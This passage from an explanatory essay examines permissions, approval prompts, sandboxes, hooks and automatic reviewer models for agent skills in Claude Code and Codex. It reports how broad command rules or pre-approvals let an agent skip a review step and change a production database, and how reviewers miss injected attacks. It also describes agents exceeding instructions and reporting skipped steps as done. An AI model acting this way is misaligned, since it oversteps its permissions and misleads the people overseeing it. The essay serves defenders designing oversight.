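Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash of the skill's files during the scan and checking it before each run. This would catch a change to the installed copy, but it would break skills that update themselves. It wouldn't catch a change to the online checklist, because the agent can read a web page into its context without changing the skill's files.

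## Permissions, approvals and records while a skill is in use

A hash can confirm that the migration skill on a developer's machine is the version the team approved, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do while following the skill. Those limits depend on the permissions the agent already has and how the harness enforces them.

### Whose authority a skill acts with

A skill normally has no account, password or permissions of its own. When the agent runs a skill's `backup.sh` on a developer's machine, the script runs with the developer's access. If the developer can delete a table in production, so can a script in any installed skill, unless something outside the skill prevents it. The database log would show the account that connected, probably the developer's, but not the skill.

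Li, Wu and colleagues describe a consent gap between what a user approves and what a skill can then do. The user approves the actions declared in the skill's description and header, plus any others they noticed in the instructions, but the skill can direct the agent to take any action the agent has available. The migration skill declares a backup, a migration file, some tests and use of the staging database, but the agent might also be able to read login keys and push code to a public repository.

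The approval also carries over to later sessions and still applies after the skill's text changes, because it is tied to the skill's name and not to a particular version. In December 2025, researchers exploited this gap to run live ransomware through a skill.

The size of the gap depends on the harness. Li, Wu and colleagues describe an installed skill as able to act without the user confirming each action, but this is overstated for a harness that requires the user's approval before running commands. They also note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full access in Claude Code, where isolation is optional.

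*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found an even wider range of safety controls. The only safety controls in mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, are limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex has command rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox on three operating systems.

### A header field that removes prompts

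The standard header has one permissions field, `allowed-tools`, and its name is misleading. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, in Claude Code the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking, while every other tool stays available under the usual rules. CodeSignal's *Configuring Skills with Frontmatter*, part of a programming course, instead presents `allowed-tools` as a safety limit for skills that should only read files. A separate Claude Code field, `disallowed-tools`, does remove tools, but only until the user's next message.

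According to Li, Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read `allowed-tools`. A line that loosens permissions in another Anthropic product therefore has no effect in the SDK.

Suppose the project's migration tool is called `migrate`, and the skill's author wants to avoid a prompt at step 4:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(migrate *)
```

This line pre-approves every `migrate` command, including those for production, until the user sends another message. If the agent follows step 5 and stops to ask for permission, the user's reply ends the pre-approval, so in manual mode Claude Code asks again before running the production command. But if the agent ignores step 5 and carries on in the same turn, it changes production without a prompt. A narrower entry, such as `Bash(migrate --env staging *)`, would avoid this.

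Claude Code applies a skill's `allowed-tools` field even in an automated run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic therefore advises reading that field in any skill in a repository before starting Claude Code there.

A Claude Code skill can also contain commands that the harness runs while loading it, adding their output to the instructions. The model can't block these commands, because they run before it receives the text. Claude Code never asks the user to approve them. Except in auto mode, which has a second model review actions, it cancels the load unless the permission rules allow the command. The skill's own `allowed-tools` line can grant that permission, but a user's or company's rules to deny a command or ask first override it.

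### Controls that bind the program

| Control | How it works | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step in SKILL.md | The model receives an instruction | The model skips it |
| Approval prompt | The harness holds the action until a person answers | The person approves without checking |
| Command rule | The harness compares the command with a pattern, then allows it, blocks it or asks | The pattern is too broad, or the command is hidden inside a script |
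| Hook | The harness runs a check at a fixed point, such as before each file edit | The check tests the wrong thing |
| Sandbox | The operating system refuses access beyond set limits | The harm happens within those limits |
| Network policy | A proxy allows or blocks each destination, or asks | The agent sends data to an allowed destination |
| Second model | The harness asks another model whether to proceed | That model misjudges the action |

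Only the first control depends entirely on the model doing the work. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which changes what can happen next. Step 5 is advisory because a user's "no" in the conversation only adds text to the context window, and the agent can still issue the production command. Answering "no" to the harness's own prompt prevents the command from running.

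Anthropic recommends a hook instead of an instruction for a rule that must hold every time. For example, a team could write a hook that blocks `migrate --env production` unless the production database has a recent backup. A skill can define its own hooks in its header, and these run until the session ends, so a reviewer should read those lines as code.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines these controls for its own staff. Codex works in a sandbox that limits where it can write. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Command rules let Codex do some things without asking, such as inspect a server cluster, and can block dangerous commands. Administrators set requirements that individual users can't override.

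Codex also has a separate approval category for skills, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026). The sample settings there allow these approval prompts during development and turn them off for automated runs.

Harness makers seem to be relying less on instructions alone. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses one quarter apart and found that rules about the agent's behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration.

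### The production step under three settings

Suppose a user tells Codex, "Let customers save a second phone number, and get it live today." The agent applies the migration to staging, skips step 5 and issues `migrate --env production`. It can read the production password in a settings file.

In **full access** mode, Codex has no sandbox and shows no approval prompts, so the command runs. Step 5 was the only safeguard, and the agent did not follow it.

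By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access, so the agent has to request approval to run the command outside it. If a person reviews the request, they may notice the problem because the command contains the word "production", but they can't tell from the command whether the agent made a backup. If a second model reviews it, that model has to decide whether "get it live today" authorises this change. The user probably wanted the feature in production but hadn't agreed to skip the review in step 5.

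A broad command rule can bypass both reviewers. If `migrate` is a Python program and the user has allowed every command that begins with `python`, the agent can run it outside the sandbox without asking anyone.

Codex lets users turn off approval prompts while keeping the sandbox on. The agent then can't get an exception, so any command the sandbox blocks will fail, regardless of what the model or the user intended. For example, a step that uses a staging server fails unless the network policy allows access to that server.

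That exception can become outdated, just as a skill can. In the earlier example, a network rule that still allowed connections to `db-2` after it became the production server would have let the migration through. It would be safer to keep the production password away from the agent and have a separate deployment system apply migrations that someone has approved.

This example is realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes attempted migrations on a production database.

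### How carefully people review commands

That article reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, although nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

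Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Using both the testers and auto mode as reviewers would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose customers depend on the database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. The experiment is still hard to dismiss, because even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

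Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, where it didn't need permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Automatic review approved 713 of these and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

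These proportions depend on the work and on the sandbox's limits. A team that often changes databases would probably need more exceptions than one that edits web pages. But if people check less carefully after dozens of approval prompts, a sandbox that removes the routine ones should make their remaining decisions more reliable.

### What automatic approval misses

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a second model, called the classifier, which makes a quick decision to allow or block each one. If it decides to block an action, it reconsiders with more reasoning. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%.

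The developers' tests found these miss rates:

| Harness and test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, the 1,053 commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Codex, artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex, artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
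| Codex, artificial prompt injections of all kinds | 9.8% |

The 17% result covers the most realistic cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It might make the same mistake with "get it live today".

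The last two rows also matter for databases. Codex's 0.7% rate covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and altered data, which a bad migration can also cause. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious.

The two reviewers also receive different information. Claude Code's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent's arguments for a dangerous action, or arguments planted in a file, from reaching the classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer gets a condensed record that can include tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can occasionally look up missing facts.

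This difference probably affects skills. If SKILL.md reaches the agent as a tool result, Claude Code's classifier won't receive it. A malicious skill's text then can't influence the classifier, but the classifier also lacks the instruction that step 5 requires approval. When the agent runs a bundled script, the classifier may receive only the command that starts it. The Codex reviewer could use the skill's text to detect a missing step, but a malicious skill could also mislead the reviewer. Neither company reports separate results for skills.

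Two outside groups have tested auto mode, both in projects with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 attacks hidden in outside content, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% with permission checks off, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. The same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, which is better evidence that review by a second model helps. The attacks didn't involve skills, though, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

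Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production themselves. The tester results don't contradict this advice, because deliberately reviewing one production migration is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. I expect deliberate review to work better for migrations, though the tester results can't show this.

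### What a reviewer of the code change can't see

After the agent finishes, a colleague usually reviews the diff, which shows the lines that changed. For the phone-number feature, the diff contains a migration file and some edits to a form. It doesn't show whether the agent loaded the migration skill, which version it followed or whether it made the backup. Jarmak describes the same problem for coding agents in general, where the tests pass and the diff is short but the reviewer may not have seen the riskiest decisions.

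OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer that could explore the whole repository and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that relied on the diff. Human reviewers can also look beyond the diff, but they can't find a skill's version in the repository if nobody recorded it.

The missing information matters most when a skill has a fault. Suppose an old version of the migration skill led agents to create columns without the indexes that keep searches fast. A reviewer might correct one migration without realising that the skill had caused the problem. If the team had recorded the skill version used for each migration, it could find all the others made with the faulty version.

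A useful record for one migration might look like this:

```yaml
session: 7c31
requested_by: maria
model_and_harness: exact versions of both
skill: database-migration
skill_hash: hash of the folder when the agent loaded it
loaded_by: model
commands:
  - run: scripts/backup.sh
    result: success
  - run: migrate --env production
    approved_by: automatic reviewer
    result: success
code_commit: 91be4d0
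```

The harness should write this record, because an agent can overstate what it did. The harness should also hash the skill when the agent loads it. Claude Code notices edits to skill files during a session and, while the session is active, checks about every ten minutes for updates to skills from a user's Claude account. Text already in the conversation does not change, so by the end of the session the file on disk may differ from the instructions the agent followed.

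Codex can export logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use and network access decisions, but OpenAI's list of these events doesn't mention a skill's name or version. If the agent opened SKILL.md with an ordinary command, the log might show the file's path. OpenAI's security team uses the logs to investigate alerts. An AI system compares the original request with the agent's actions and approvals and passes its analysis to a person.

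A Claude Code skill can include the session ID in its text, and one of Anthropic's example skills uses the ID to name a log file. The model has to write that log itself, so the log may be incomplete in exactly the sessions where the agent ignored its instructions. Claude Code can also report how often each skill is used, which helps with tidying up a collection but doesn't link a skill to a particular code change.

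### Rules for a team

A team can keep its skills in the same repository as its code, so that changes to them go through the same review. The database team would be the natural owner of the migration skill, and the repository could require that team's approval for any edit. The owner should also check the skill when the servers change, since the staging address in the earlier example became outdated without anyone editing the skill.

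Reviewers should check the header especially carefully, because a new `allowed-tools` entry lets the agent do more without asking for permission. A new sentence in the instructions may change the agent's behavior, but it doesn't remove the need for permission.

Companies can set some rules centrally. In Claude Code, an administrator can install skills for everyone, and these take priority over personal and project skills with the same name. Permission rules can allow or deny skills by name, but a rule that allows `database-migration` doesn't check whether someone has changed the skill's contents. Separate settings make Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills and block the commands that these skills run while loading.

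Most of this is ordinary software practice applied to a new kind of file. The vendors have measured how sandboxes affect the number of prompts and how often reviewers miss dangerous commands. They give no comparable measurements in their guidance on shared skills and central rules, so the case for ownership and allow lists rests on experience with other software. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that official advice still relies on users installing skills only from trusted sources, which doesn't help when a trusted skill is out of date.

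### Whether written procedures help oversight

Skills could also make agents easier to supervise. Without the migration skill, the backup routine might exist only in an engineer's memory. Writing it down lets the team debate the routine before anyone uses it and gives reviewers an agreed standard for judging the agent's work, so a missing backup is clearly a departure from step 1.

Han and colleagues' compliance tests used public skills as checklists for agents' actions, and a company could check its own agents' records in a similar way. People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. But they may reject plans because they want a different feature, so the difference doesn't show that they notice more dangers in plans.

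The written procedure can also give a false sense of security. If an agent skips a step but reports it as done in the skill's own words, a reviewer who reads only the skill and the report will have no sign that it was skipped.

The skill is therefore more useful as a checklist for reading the harness's log than as evidence of what happened. Researchers could test directly whether it helps human reviewers in practice by giving them the same faulty migrations with and without the skill and the log, and counting the faults they find.
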